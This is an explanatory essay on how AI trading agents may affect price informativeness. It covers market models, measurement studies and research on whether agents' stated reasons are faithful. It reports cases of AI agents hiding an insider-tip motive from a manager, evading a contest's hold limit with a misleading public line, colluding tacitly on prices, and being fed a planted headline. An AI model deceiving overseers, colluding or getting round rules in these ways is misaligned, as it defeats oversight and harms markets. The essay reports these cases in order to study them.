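# Whether prices set by AI trading agents remain informative when their reasoning is opaque

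## Prices, traders and AI agents

A market price is the amount at which buyers and sellers trade an asset at a given moment. People also use it as evidence. A company's managers look at its share price before deciding whether to expand, lenders and regulators watch it for signs of trouble, and newspapers quote the price of an election contract as the odds of the result. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, the economist Spyros Galanis (2026) traces the idea behind this use to Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that an economy needs prices to pool knowledge scattered among many people.

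Prices come from orders, and until recently people decided nearly every order, either directly or through rules they had written. Software that has learned its own way of trading now places some orders, and often nobody, including its owners, can explain why it bought or sold. Whether prices formed partly from these orders remain informative depends on how prices come to carry information.

### How an order moves a price

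Suppose a small drug company is waiting for a regulator's decision. Each share will be worth $20 if the regulator approves the company's drug and $10 if it doesn't. That amount is the share's **fundamental value**, meaning what the asset will eventually pay its holder. The public thinks approval and refusal are equally likely, so the share trades at $15.

A few traders are **informed traders**, who know something about fundamental value that the price does not yet reflect. One is a specialist who has read the trial data more closely than anyone else. She is sure that approval is coming and will buy at any price below $20. Most of the others are **noise traders**, who buy or sell for reasons unrelated to fundamental value. One sells to pay for a roof repair, and another buys because her salary has just come in. They all trade with a **market maker**, a firm that quotes prices and takes the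 other side of whatever orders arrive.

The market maker cannot tell the specialist from the man with the roof. Suppose it knows only that one trader in five is informed, and that noise traders are as likely to buy as to sell. If approval is coming, informed traders buy, and the probability that the next order is a purchase is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6. If refusal is coming, informed traders sell, and that probability falls to 0.4. A purchase is therefore one and a half times as likely before an approval as before a refusal. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, a single purchase moves the odds of approval from 1:1 to 3:2, a probability of 60%. A share is then worth $16 on average, and the market maker has to charge the buyer that much to break even.

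A second purchase raises the price to about $16.92. A sale cancels a purchase, so the price in this example depends only on the **order flow**, which is purchases minus sales over the period. Once purchases exceed sales by five, the price is about $18.84 and reflects the good news, even though the specialist told nobody.

This is a simplified version of a model that Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published in 1985. Albert Kyle published another model with much the same types of participants that year. Galanis points out that such models need noise traders. If everyone who came to trade knew more than the market maker, the market maker would lose on every deal and stop quoting prices. Without noise traders, an informed trader's first order would also reveal that she was informed.

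Other traders also learn from the price. When it rises, they guess that somebody knows something, combine that guess with what they already know, and trade again. Economists call this pooling of knowledge **information aggregation**. It is hard for traders because they have to reason about what others know, and about what those others think everyone else knows.

Nobody in the story gave a reason for an order. The market maker managed without reasons, knowing only that a fifth of the traders were informed.

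### Three kinds of automated trader

Computers have placed orders for decades, and many firms now leave most of their trading decisions to automated processes, according to *AI in Trading* (2026) from the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body whose members are firms in the wholesale markets. These processes use very different kinds of software, which vary in how much a person can learn by inspecting them.

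A **rule-based algorithm** follows rules written by a programmer. A common type splits a large order into small trades and spreads them through the day in line with trading volume, to get close to the day's average price. Its owner can read the code to explain why it bought 400 shares at 11:05. An outsider sees only the orders, but may well recognise the pattern. Many of these programs now contain some AI. FMSB describes a version in which a learned model forecasts volumes and prices while fixed rules still split and schedule the order. The forecast may be hard to explain, but the code still shows how the program turns it into orders.

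Engineers choose a reward for a **reinforcement-learning agent**, such as profit less a penalty for risk, and the agent finds its own strategy by trial and error. FMSB imagines two dealers who each use such an agent to make markets in the bonds of mid-sized companies. Each agent adjusts its prices and order sizes based on its own results, with little human input. Its owner can read the reward and the trading record, but the strategy is a mass of numbers that the agent does not explain. FMSB accepts that with advanced techniques a firm may be unable to trace an output back to particular inputs. It advises putting less effort into explaining such models and more into monitoring what they do.

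An **LLM agent** runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. It can read news, company reports and prices, and it writes out its reasoning before placing an order. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on these systems, contrasts them with the older "black-box" models of quantitative finance, which output a predicted price or return without any reasoning. An LLM agent's owner can read the customer's instructions, the data the agent fetched and the reasons it stated. It is much less certain that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the trade. Xia and colleagues treat the match between explanation and action as something designers still have to secure, by keeping structured logs and by tying the agent's reasoning to the data it actually observed. Other people in the market normally see none of the material available to the owner.

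Here, "AI trading agent" means only software of the second and third kinds, which chooses its own trades by learned behaviour. This definition affects any count of such agents, because much of what firms call AI in trading is a forecasting model inside a program of the first kind.

### How much AI agents trade at the end of 2026

Professional firms do not yet seem to use AI agents much for trading. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech on 30 June, Sarah Breeden (2026) said that trading firms "for now" mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Her source was the FMSB's February review, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

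In the FMSB review, the use that practitioners mention most is AI as an input to a larger system, such as a price forecast or a measure of how easily an asset will sell. The review reports that no market-facing AI runs with full autonomy and that, as far as FMSB understands, nobody uses generative AI (the family that includes language models) to trade directly. In one of its worked scenarios, a currency dealer uses language models to turn news and central bank documents into a signal, but keeps them several steps away from any client because they are slow. Reinforcement learning is used much closer to the market in the same scenario, where it helps decide how to execute orders and adjusts the prices the dealer quotes, subject to separate limits on price, size and position. If learning software already influences professional prices, it most likely does so through uses like these.

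This account may not be reliable, because FMSB based it on conversations with its own members, who have some interest in showing that existing controls are adequate, and gives no counts. *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), from the European Union's markets regulator, ESMA, reports a survey with 728 responses from the third quarter of 2025. It found some use of AI in portfolio management and algorithmic trading, with uneven uptake. But 319 of the responses came from Portugal and Malta, and only 12% came from firms with more than 250 staff, so the survey may be a poor guide to the dealers who handle most of the volume. In *FILS US 2026*, the trade journalist Dan Barnes (2026) reported much the same from firms preparing for a conference in Boston. Live use in core trading was limited, and one participant's answer was "not yet". Barnes also suspected that firms were publicly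 describing only the more conservative part of what they were building.

AI can affect prices without placing an order, as when a human analyst reads a model's summary of an earnings report and then buys the share. Galanis cites Sheng and colleagues (2026), who found that hedge funds that had adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 2 to 4% a year higher than funds that had not. This is consistent with AI-assisted research having some value in trading, though funds that adopt early may also differ in other ways.

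Small investors have given AI agents more autonomy than professionals have. On 27 May 2026 the American brokerage Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own choice of AI agent to a separate account, at first for shares only. The agent can use only the money in that account, and it can send orders without the customer's input on each one. Robinhood states in its disclosures that it does not control, supervise, monitor or audit these agents. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) lists similar products from the broker Public at the end of March and from Coinbase and SoFi in June.

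The newest figures show that customers have been quick to open agent accounts but have put very little money in them. Robinhood (2026) reported that by 29 September more than 150,000 customers had opened such accounts and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. A use can be a look-up of market data, so this figure is not a count of trades. The company also announced agents inside its own app for customers who have none to connect. These agents ask the customer to approve each trade unless the customer turns that setting off. A month later, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), the company told investors that agent accounts held over $250 million of the nearly $400 billion on its platform. That is about 0.06%, or roughly $1,700 per account. Sums of this size can hardly move the price of a large company's shares, although they might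 affect the price of a thinly traded one.

When an agent buys 50 shares through one of these accounts, other traders can't tell why from the purchase alone. The agent might be rebalancing a long-term investor's portfolio, which is one of Robinhood's own examples and is close to textbook noise trading. It might also be acting on data from the subscriptions added in the September launch, which supply congressional trading records or social media chatter, with satellite images to follow. An agent might find real information in this data or mistake noise for information.

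Within a month, on 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of the US House of Representatives sent 13 questions to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, and asked for answers by 31 July. Most concern liability and investor protection, but two bear directly on prices: whether the SEC had studied the risk that agents with similar training data would trade alike, and whether it had assessed the risk of agents acting on invented, outdated or planted information. The members also complained that the output of generative AI can be hard to predict, reproduce or audit. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the blog elmerdata.ai (2026), reports finding no public reply by 13 August.

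Most of what researchers know about how AI agents affect prices therefore comes from outside real markets. Of the 185 studies that Xia and colleagues collected up to the end of September 2026, 80 tested a system that issued trades, whether in a live market, a simulation, a benchmark or a backtest. A backtest runs an agent over past prices. It can suggest whether the agent would have made money, but the agent's orders do not change those prices, so it cannot show how such agents affect them. To study that, researchers have to build a market and fill it with agents. In the first wave of his experiment, Galanis ran 1,772 small markets, each with three language-model traders that held separate pieces of information about a contract that paid 0 or 1. The Bank of England is running simulations with other central banks to see which features of an agent's design make agents herd. In experiments like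 these the researcher knows the fundamental value and can check the price against it, which is rarely possible on an exchange. The drawback is that the researcher also chooses the traders, the stakes and the rules.

### The same orders without the reasons

Opaque reasoning does not by itself change the price. In the drug company example, suppose purchases outnumber sales by five. In one version of the market, the orders come from people who could explain them. In the other, AI agents place exactly the same orders and nobody can say why. A market maker who still believes that one trader in five is informed will quote $18.84 in both.

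They may affect how useful the price is as evidence. Suppose that only one trader in twenty in the second market is informed. Five net purchases then justify a price of about $16.23, or a 62% chance of approval, so anyone who reads $18.84 as an 88% chance is badly wrong. Or suppose that the five purchases came from copies of one model that had misread the same press release. Then they deserve no more weight than a single purchase, and perhaps none. In both cases the reader knows the orders but misjudges the **price mapping**, the statistical relation between what traders know and the resulting price. The question is whether people can know that relation well enough without knowing why any particular trader traded.

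Opacity does harm of its own only where somebody who knew the agents' reasons could have traded, or interpreted the price, differently. AI agents might also know less than the people they replace, make the same mistakes as each other, or compete less hard. These are separate problems, because any of them could make prices worse even if every agent published an honest account of each trade.

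## What it means for a price to be informative

A price is informative to a reader if seeing it leaves that reader less uncertain about fundamental value. The usual yardstick for uncertainty is variance, the average squared distance between the value and the reader's best estimate of it. Write v for fundamental value and p for the price. **Price informativeness** is then the share of the variance that the price removes:

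1 − Var(v | p) / Var(v)

Var(v) is the variance of the value before the reader sees the price, and Var(v | p) is the variance that remains afterwards. The measure runs from 0, when the price is no help, to 1, when the reader can work out the value exactly.

Suppose a reader's best guess is that a share is worth $100, with a variance of 100, so the guess is typically off by about $10. The share trades at its true value plus an error with a variance of 50, caused by noise traders. If both errors are normally distributed, the reader can combine the guess and the price by adding their precisions, where precision is one divided by the variance. The guess has a precision of 1/100 and the price adds 1/50, which makes 3/100. The variance falls to 100/3, or about 33.3, so the price has removed two thirds of the uncertainty. The new estimate lies two thirds of the way from the old guess to the price,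 so if the price is $115, the new estimate is $110.

The formula also applies to the drug company whose shares will be worth $10 or $20. At even odds the variance is 25. A single order moves the probability of approval to 60% or 40%. Either way the variance falls only to 24, so the first order's price removes 4% of the uncertainty. After five net purchases the variance is about 10.3, and 59% of the uncertainty is gone.

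### Hard to beat, liquid or stable

People often judge a market by qualities that are easier to see than informativeness, such as how hard it is to beat. A market is hard to beat when nobody can expect unusual profits from trading on what they know, which is roughly what Eugene Fama's 1970 definition of an efficient market implies. A price in such a market can still be uninformative. If the drug regulator will decide by tossing a coin tomorrow, no amount of research can beat today's price of $15, but that price removes none of the uncertainty. A price can also be informative but easy to beat. If a share always trades at exactly $3 below its value, anyone who knows about the $3 can work out the value from the price.

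The American stock market may be an example of a price that is hard to beat but not very informative. Bond (2025), in *How well do financial prices aggregate dispersed information?*, estimated how much a typical investor privately knows about the market's next annual dividend. This knowledge removes about 22% of the uncertainty left to an outsider who has the full record of prices and dividends. The market price removes only about 1.6% of the uncertainty about the next dividend. Yet the investor's knowledge adds only 0.03 to 0.04 percentage points to their return, because most movement in share prices comes from changes in the return that investors demand for holding shares, which knowing the next dividend hardly helps to predict. These figures are approximations built on other economists' estimates, and they cover only the next annual dividend, so they don't show that share prices are uninformative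 about everything.

People also confuse liquidity with informativeness. An asset is liquid when people can trade a lot of it quickly without moving the price much. If the market maker in the drug example knew that none of its customers was informed, it could fill every order at $15. The market would be perfectly liquid and the price would contain no information. If half the customers were informed, a single purchase would push the price to $17.50. Trading would cost more, but that one price would remove 25% of the uncertainty instead of 4%.

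Liquidity can make prices more informative, because a trader who can buy a large amount cheaply has more to gain from research. But greater liquidity doesn't always make prices more informative. Galanis cites studies in which algorithmic trading improved liquidity, and work by Weller (2018) showing that it can also reduce how much information traders gather.

A stable price can also be uninformative. A price fixed by government decree is perfectly stable but contains no news. When the specialist's knowledge gets out and the drug company's shares jump from $15 to $20, the price is volatile but fully informative. Price swings reflect both noise and news, so a calmer market may have less of either. *Volatility and Informativeness* (Dávila and Parlatore, 2023) shows that informativeness and volatility rise together where prices contain a lot of information, but move in opposite directions where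 they contain little. Data from 1963 to 2017 put most US stocks in the second group. A calmer price is therefore a mildly good sign for most shares, but it can't replace a direct measure of informativeness.

### Forecasting and revelatory efficiency

A price can predict fundamental value very well and still be useless to the people running the company. *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, 2012) distinguishes two properties. **Forecasting efficiency** is how well a price predicts fundamental value. **Revelatory efficiency** is how much information the price provides that decision-makers, such as managers, lenders and regulators, need and don't already have.

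Suppose a machine maker signs a contract that fixes its profits for next year, and publishes the terms. Traders work out the profit to the dollar and the share price adjusts to match. Forecasting efficiency is perfect, but the managers who signed the contract learn nothing from the price. Bai, Philippon and Savov (2013), in *Have Financial Markets Become More Informative?*, use a measure that makes this precise. If m stands for everything the managers already know, revelatory efficiency is the further fall in their variance when they add the price:

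Var(v | m) − Var(v | m, p)

The difference is zero for the machine maker because both terms are zero, but it can be nonzero for other firms. Managers usually know more about their own firm than any one trader does, but they may know less about rivals, customers and the wider economy.

A price can forecast a firm's value accurately because it has failed to reveal information the firm's managers needed. Bond and colleagues describe a 1997 model by James Dow and Gary Gorton in which a firm invests in a project only if its share price signals that the project is good. If the managers think the price is uninformative, they don't invest. Traders who foresee this have no reason to research the project, so the price stays uninformative about whether the project is good. The price still forecasts the firm's value accurately, because it correctly reflects that the firm won't invest. The firm may have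 given up a good project, and a test of forecasting accuracy would not detect the loss.

Bond and colleagues also discuss decisions that are based on a price and also affect it. Suppose a bank's shares could be worth anything up to $100 each without help, and the government adds $30 of value per share if that figure is below $40. Traders know the bank's condition and expect the rescue, so they will pay $60 for a share that is worth $60 without help and also $60 for one that is worth $30 without help. The price is an exact forecast in both cases, but an official who sees it can't tell whether the bank needs the money unless she has some information of her own.

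### One price and three readers

Both variances in the opening formula describe somebody's uncertainty, so the same price can be more informative to one reader than to another, even if it contains no noise. For example, a thermometer's reading may rise and fall exactly with the temperature, and so carry full information about it, but a person who doesn't know the scale can't tell from a reading of 47 whether she needs a coat. If the marks are evenly spaced, she can work out the scale from two readings, one in melting ice and one in boiling water.

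If a known rule doubled every price, readers could halve the prices and lose no information. Readers who don't know how information maps to prices need repeated comparisons of the two to learn it, because prices contain noise and the mapping may change when different people or programs start trading.

In the earlier example, the share had a prior variance of 100 and the price had noise of 50. Suppose another trader has done her own research, with an error variance of 100 that is unrelated to the noise in the price. Her research cuts her variance to 50, and the price then cuts it to 25. The price removes half of her remaining uncertainty, compared with two thirds for a reader who had done no research.

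She may also be better at interpreting the price, because she knows why she wants to trade. If she suddenly wants to hold more shares for reasons unrelated to dividends, others may too, so part of a price rise is probably noise. Bond estimates that this clue would leave an investor with no private news about dividends with at most about 4% less uncertainty than an outsider with the same public record.

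A statistician with no private information can match thousands of past prices with what the assets eventually paid. From these pairs she can estimate the mapping without asking traders for their reasons, and she then gets the full two thirds. Her method works only while the mapping stays the same. If AI agents replaced half the traders next month, her record would describe the old market, and she might not notice until enough new results had come in.

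An official with one price and no record is in a much weaker position, because she sees $115 without knowing how noisy the market is. Her best estimate is $110 if the noise has a variance of 50, but only $101.50 if the variance is 900, in which case the price removes just a tenth of her uncertainty. A price of $115 would be unremarkable in either market, so it hardly helps her tell which one she is in. Knowing who traded, and why, could partly make up for the missing record.

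A competent market maker can solve her problem only if it knows what share of traders is informed, and it would need a record of its own to learn that. The market maker in the drug example knew that one trader in five was informed, so it had already allowed for noise, and anybody could use its quote as the best estimate without adjusting it.

### Measuring informativeness in real markets

Fundamental value is hard to observe even afterwards, so researchers usually use companies' later reported earnings instead. Bai and colleagues did this for the non-financial companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, with data from 1960 to 2014. For each year, they estimated how well differences in firms' market valuations predicted differences in their earnings one to five years later, controlling for current earnings and industry. They multiplied the regression coefficient on valuation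 by the spread of valuations across firms. The result is the typical size of the earnings differences that prices predict, in dollars per dollar of assets. It is the square root of the variance that the price removes, which would be √66.7, or about 8.2, in the worked example.

The measure rose from about 0.04 in 1960 to 0.07 by the end of the period at a five-year horizon, and from 0.03 to 0.05 at a three-year horizon. It barely changed at one year, where current earnings are already a good guide to the next year's earnings. Bai and colleagues reported no improvement in their first draft. They changed their conclusion after adjusting for inflation, correcting for firms that left the stock exchange and adding the five-year horizon, which shows how sensitive such results are to method.

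They also argue that revelatory efficiency rose. Firms' investment, including research spending, became a better predictor of their later earnings, which suggests that managers knew more. Fuller disclosure to investors would not by itself explain this, because it would not have taught managers anything. But the evidence is indirect, since managers could have learned more from inside their own firms rather than from prices.

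The improvement was limited to the largest firms. *Where Has All the Data Gone?* (Farboodi, Matray and colleagues, 2020) applied nearly the same measure to all listed non-financial firms. Between 1962 and 2010, the five-year trend rose from 0.048 to 0.064 for the 500 largest firms and fell from 0.054 to about 0.003 for the rest. Among the large firms, the gains came from growth firms, whose shares are expensive relative to the assets on their books.

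Bai and colleagues had also noticed a decline outside the S&P 500, but thought it probably reflected a change in the kinds of firms listed, as many small and young companies joined NASDAQ. Farboodi and colleagues tested this with a model that splits the measure into three factors: how volatile earnings are relative to prices, how persistent earnings are, and how much investors know. The knowledge factor rose for large growth firms and was flat or falling for the others, so a change in the mix of firms does not seem to fully explain the decline. They suggest that investors concentrated their research on the biggest firms because they could place the biggest bets there. These results depend on the model, which assumes a simple process for earnings.

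Dávila and Parlatore (2018), in *Identifying Price Informativeness*, object that measures of this type mix up how much a price reveals with how variable earnings are. If the prior variance in the worked example doubled to 200 and the noise doubled to 100, the price would still remove two thirds of the variance, but the amount removed would double.

Their own method runs in the opposite direction, one stock at a time. They regress the stock's price on its current earnings and its next earnings, which investors could only partly have known when they traded. Then they drop the next earnings and measure how much worse the regression fits. After a correction, the difference in fit gives the share of uncertainty about the next earnings surprise that the price removes. With normal distributions, this share is the formula at the start of the section, applied to that surprise.

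For US stocks from 1963 to 2017, the average share was 5% and the median was 2%. In the version published by Dávila and Parlatore (2025), both have risen steadily since the mid-1980s, and large, heavily traded stocks score higher. The rise in the median is hard to reconcile with the decline that Farboodi and colleagues found outside the largest firms. The results may differ partly because one method uses the next earnings report and the other uses earnings several years away.

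None of these measures can identify the effect of AI trading, because they use prices and company accounts, which don't record who placed the orders. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, notes that researchers have no data on which market players rely on which algorithms. The measures also need earnings data that arrive years later. With data ending in 2014, Bai and colleagues could measure five-year informativeness only up to 2009, and the same measure for 2026 prices will require 2031 earnings. The stock-by-stock method needs a long series of prices for each company, and if AI agents changed the mapping partway through, the regression would combine data from before and after the change.

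A list of every AI agent's trades would help to show whether the agents make prices less informative, but it would not be enough. *Evaluating Price Informativeness and its Determinants* reports that prices are less informative when uncertainty is high, when few analysts follow a firm and when small investors hold a large fraction of its shares. Agents connected to retail brokerage accounts may well favour shares that small investors already hold. The prices of those shares could then be less informative than others even if the agents had no effect on them.

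## What is opaque about an AI trader, and what can be recovered

A full list of an AI agent's trades would show what it bought and when, but often not why. **Opacity** is an observer's inability to tell why a trader trades, either from its orders or from its own explanation. A regulator can remove one kind of opacity by looking up a trading account, but other kinds remain even for the agent's owner.

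### Five things an observer may not know

Suppose somebody buys 2,000 shares of the drug company at $15, three days before the regulator's decision.

Other traders probably don't know who the buyer is. This is normal in human markets, because exchanges generally show orders without names. With AI agents, one model can also run behind thousands of accounts with different owners, and the account records don't have to name the model. Even the firm that runs an agent may be unsure which model is trading. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a November 2026 survey by Ren, Zhang and colleagues, points out that vendors update the models they host, so the version now running may not be the one the firm tested.

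The motive is often hidden too. A human buyer may be an informed trader or a noise trader. An AI agent's motive is the goal its owner set plus whatever in its inputs prompted the order. The goal is easy to find out, but a goal like "make money" explains almost nothing about why the agent bought at a particular time.

A trader's strategy is the general rule that links what it observes to what it does. Hedge funds guard theirs closely, but somebody at the fund can normally describe it. The owner of a reinforcement-learning agent usually can't describe the agent's strategy. An LLM agent's strategy may also depend on details that its owner thinks trivial. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes Alpha Arena, a public contest in late 2025 in which six language models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money. Early test prompts listed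 prices from newest to oldest. Despite explicit notes, several models read them as oldest to newest, so they could mistake a rising market for a falling one. An outsider who had learned such an agent's habits from its trading record could not know that somebody had reordered its data.

The internal mechanism that turns inputs into a decision consists of neurons in a person and arithmetic in an AI agent. Nobody can trace a human trader's order back through her brain. The agent is less opaque in one way, because anyone who has the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it) can record every step of the arithmetic, although working out what the steps mean is much harder.

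Finally, the reasons a trader states may not be the real ones. People mislead their managers and misremember their own reasons. LLM agents produce many reasons. In Alpha Arena, for example, a Claude model bought bitcoin and gave a written justification, a price target, a stop-loss, a condition for abandoning the trade and a confidence score of 0.72. It then re-evaluated the position 443 times over nearly sixteen hours.

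All five kinds of opacity therefore exist among human traders. An AI agent can be opaque even to its owner, but the owner can run experiments on it that nobody could run on a person.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

If an LLM agent's stated reasons were reliable, its owner could learn the motive for any trade by reading them. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it correctly describes what produced the decision, so an explanation can sound sensible without being faithful. Doubts about faithfulness go back to 2023. Ren and colleagues recount that a GPT-4 trading agent that year acted on an insider tip in most runs and usually hid the real reason from its manager.

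AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) ran a more systematic test in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*. They gave four open models figures about companies, borrowers or licensed financial staff, and asked for the probability of bankruptcy, repayment or a lapsed licence. They then used SHAP values to estimate how much each figure influenced the answer. This method swaps inputs for typical ones in many combinations and records how the output changes. They classed a figure's influence as positive if higher values tended to raise the predicted probability, negative if higher values tended to lower it, and neutral if the pattern was weak.

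The researchers also asked each model which of the three labels fitted each figure. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Averaged over the three tasks, the models' answers matched the measured influence for 25% to 50% of the figures, or 29% to 57% when they were asked to add a short explanation. Sometimes a model labelled an influence positive when it was strongly negative. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models were responding to the names of the figures, such as "profit" or "liabilities".

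This is weaker evidence about trading agents than it may seem. The models had only three to nine billion parameters and predicted little better than chance. The researchers also asked what impact a figure would have "on the classification task", so a model could give a good answer about companies in general and still be marked wrong because the figure had the opposite effect on its own predictions. No model had to explain a particular decision, which is what the owner of a trading agent wants.

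Alpha Arena provides a single case closer to trading, which Ren and colleagues cite as an instance of visible reasoning that differed from internal reasoning. It occurred in a test version of the contest with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not one of the six models in the live event. In this version, the agent had to publish a one-line thought and could not choose "hold" more than three times in a row. After three holds, its internal reasoning contained complaints about the limit. It then broke the sequence by issuing a new trading plan with a bland public line, and went back to holding. Nof1 does not report how often this happened.

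In this episode, the agent's published explanation concealed its motive, which was visible in the longer reasoning it wrote beforehand. People tend to lump these two texts together, but an owner who kept the reasoning could have found the motive, while a regulator who received only the explanation could not.

A reader may not learn what matters from a model's stated reasoning, even when it is accurate. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) had nine language models set prices for competing products over 300 rounds and looked for tacit collusion, in which sellers keep holding back from competing without agreeing to or communicating. The models were not trading securities, but like traders they had to respond to one another. Lee and Park scored the stated reasons in two ways. They compared the influences a model mentioned, such as a rival's price, with those they could detect statistically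 in its behaviour. They also compared the attitude it expressed, cooperative or competitive, with the prices it then chose.

In markets with two sellers, GPT-5 described the influences on its prices most accurately, scoring 0.94 out of 1. It captured 56% of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would have earned over normal competition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 captured 98%. It scored only 0.68 for describing its influences, but it wrote openly about cooperating and priced accordingly. Across the nine models, Lee and Park found no significant relation between collusion and how accurately the models described their influences.

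Lee and Park conclude that reading an agent's reasoning can't be the only safeguard against collusion, and the GPT-5 result supports this. An auditor who checked only whether GPT-5's explanations were accurate would have passed it. The Claude result is less discouraging because, as they accept, anyone who read the text for intentions would have found them. Claude's low score on influences may also be partly an artefact of the statistical test, which checks whether changes in one series predict changes in another. A seller that keeps its price high and steady to avoid a price war produces few such changes, even if it describes that reason accurately.

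### Forecasts that match trades

Ouyang and Sui (2026), however, found in *Dissecting AI Trading* that what agents wrote was a good guide to what they did. They simulated share markets with agents built on fourteen language models. Over nearly 64,000 observations, agents that forecast higher prices were significantly more likely to be net buyers in the next round. Ouyang and Sui also counted words about buying and selling in each agent's written plan. Agents whose plans leaned towards buying were about 20 percentage points more likely to make a net purchase than agents whose plans leaned neither way. Human small investors, by contrast, act only weakly on the returns they say they expect.

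The two sets of findings are compatible, partly because of how the agents produced their answers. Each agent wrote an analysis, then its price forecasts, then its orders, all in one reply. A language model generates each piece of text based on the text before it, so the forecast became an input to the order. Ouyang and Sui offer this explanation. Plans had a similar effect, because the software copied each one into the agent's instructions for the next round.

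In agents built like this, the forecast probably helps to cause the trade. In these markets, the recent movement of the price partly caused the forecast. Agents expected rises to continue, even though their instructions told them exactly what the share was worth. An owner who read only "I expect $16" would not have learned that the agent was following a trend, but might have worked it out from the full reasoning, which often mentioned momentum.

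Agents' trades also depended on more than their forecasts. Agents were more likely to sell shares that had risen above their purchase price, a habit known in human investors as the disposition effect, even though the purchase price has no bearing on what a share will pay in future. A gain on paper made an agent about 4 percentage points more likely to be a net seller, and about 3 points more likely when Ouyang and Sui compared agents with the same average forecast.

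An LLM agent might read a planted press release about the drug company, write that it expects $18 because the trial was well designed, and buy at $15. The forecast fits the trade, but the stated reason is false. The forecast also adds little to what an observer can infer from the order, since someone who buys at $15 to make a profit must think the share is worth more. The observer needs to know where the $18 came from and whether the price already reflects that information.

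A direct test would be to overwrite an agent's forecast before it writes its orders and see whether the orders change. In related work, Ouyang and Sui added instructions that encouraged or discouraged habits such as chasing trends, and several of these instructions changed market prices. This shows that text given to an agent affects its trades, but the agent's own explanations may still be inaccurate.

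### Replaying and inspecting an agent

An owner can also investigate a trade without asking the agent about it. To test whether a headline caused a purchase, she can run the agent with and without the headline. Ren and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Paul Glasserman and Caden Lin that used this idea. When Glasserman and Lin removed company names from news headlines, GPT-3.5's readings of the news produced better returns over the period its training data covered. The model's readings had evidently been influenced by information it already had about the companies as well as by the news.

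Such experiments are harder to interpret when an agent doesn't repeat itself. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran agents repeatedly on identical cases. The agents checked suspicious transactions and handled errors in financial data, but did not trade. Anthropic and Google models accessed over the internet gave the same decision in all three runs on 64% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and task. Ren and colleagues report 50% to 96% for frontier models. Their figure seems to come from an earlier version of the study, which included a third task that Khatchadourian has since dropped because its totals and labels were inconsistent.

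Requiring all three runs to agree is a strict test, since an agent that gives its usual answer 90% of the time would pass on only 73% of cases. The models also date from 2025, and the runs with Anthropic's models left the randomness setting at its default. Consistency is not a sign of quality either. Ren and colleagues report that the most repeatable models in the study were small ones that were right only 20% to 42% of the time.

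An agent can also reach the same decision by different routes. On the data errors, Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decision in 84% of cases, but it used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. It quarantined a record with a negative trade price in all three runs, but called the tool for alerting a human in only one.

Replay can therefore establish tendencies more easily than the cause of one trade. Suppose the owner's agent buys in 45 of 50 runs with the headline and in 10 of 50 runs without it. She now knows that the headline raises the chance of a purchase from about 20% to 90%. She can't be certain that it caused Tuesday's purchase, because the agent might have bought anyway. The tendency may be more useful than the cause of one trade for judging what the agent's orders usually mean.

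Model inspection examines a model's internal computations. Ren and colleagues describe research that links patterns of activity in a language model to concepts such as risk aversion, then steers the model by strengthening or weakening those patterns. Another study estimated how likely a model was to have seen an outcome during training. Its forecasts were more accurate where that likelihood was high, but this advantage disappeared for events after its training ended, so some of its apparent foresight came from memory. Most inspection requires the model's weights or the probabilities it assigns to words, and customers of a hosted model often have neither. Interpretation can also fail. In one experiment, a rival manipulated how market data appeared to a pricing agent. Researchers could detect the attack from the model's internal activity, but detecting it didn't by itself identify which prices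 were harmful.

### Checking the agent's story against outside records

Records from exchanges, brokers and news suppliers are useful because the agent can't rewrite them. In an invented example from Ren and colleagues, an agent receives an altered headline, "NVDA upgraded", on Day 1 and stores the belief that the outlook for the chipmaker Nvidia is good. It orders 2,000 shares on Day 3 and 1,000 on Day 5, and explains that the upgrade signals further gains. This may accurately describe the agent's thinking, but the news supplier's records contain no such headline, and the broker's statement shows 2,800 shares where the agent's memory has 3,000. Outside records can therefore show that the facts behind a motive were wrong, though they can't reveal the motive by themselves.

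To reconstruct a single decision, the survey argues, a reviewer needs five things:

- the inputs, with the time each one arrived
- the agent's reasoning
- a link from the order to the intention or authority behind it
- the model version and settings
- any human approval or intervention

No study that Ren and colleagues reviewed recorded all five, and the best recorded three. Alpha Arena was one of these, recording inputs, reasoning and links to orders. The contest's trades were also made on a public blockchain, so outsiders could confirm that they happened. The survey's count is provisional because one person classified the studies, often from summaries. The survey also covers only published research, and trading firms may keep better records than researchers do.

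The gap is wider when several agents work together, such as analysts, a trader and a risk manager. In a test on failed multi-agent runs outside finance, the best method identified the agent responsible for the failure 53.5% of the time and the step that caused it only 14.2%.

### What the rules require

Most rules on trading software assume that somebody wrote down its logic and that a tested version will behave the same way until its owner changes it. The European Union's standard for algorithmic trading, RTS 6, has applied since 2018. According to Ren and colleagues, it requires investment firms to test algorithms before use, monitor them in real time, keep records and be able to shut them down. A briefing that ESMA issued to supervisors in February 2026 extends expectations about governance and explainability to AI and keeps firms fully responsible for algorithms they obtain from others.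 The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems but doesn't list algorithmic trading as a high-risk use.

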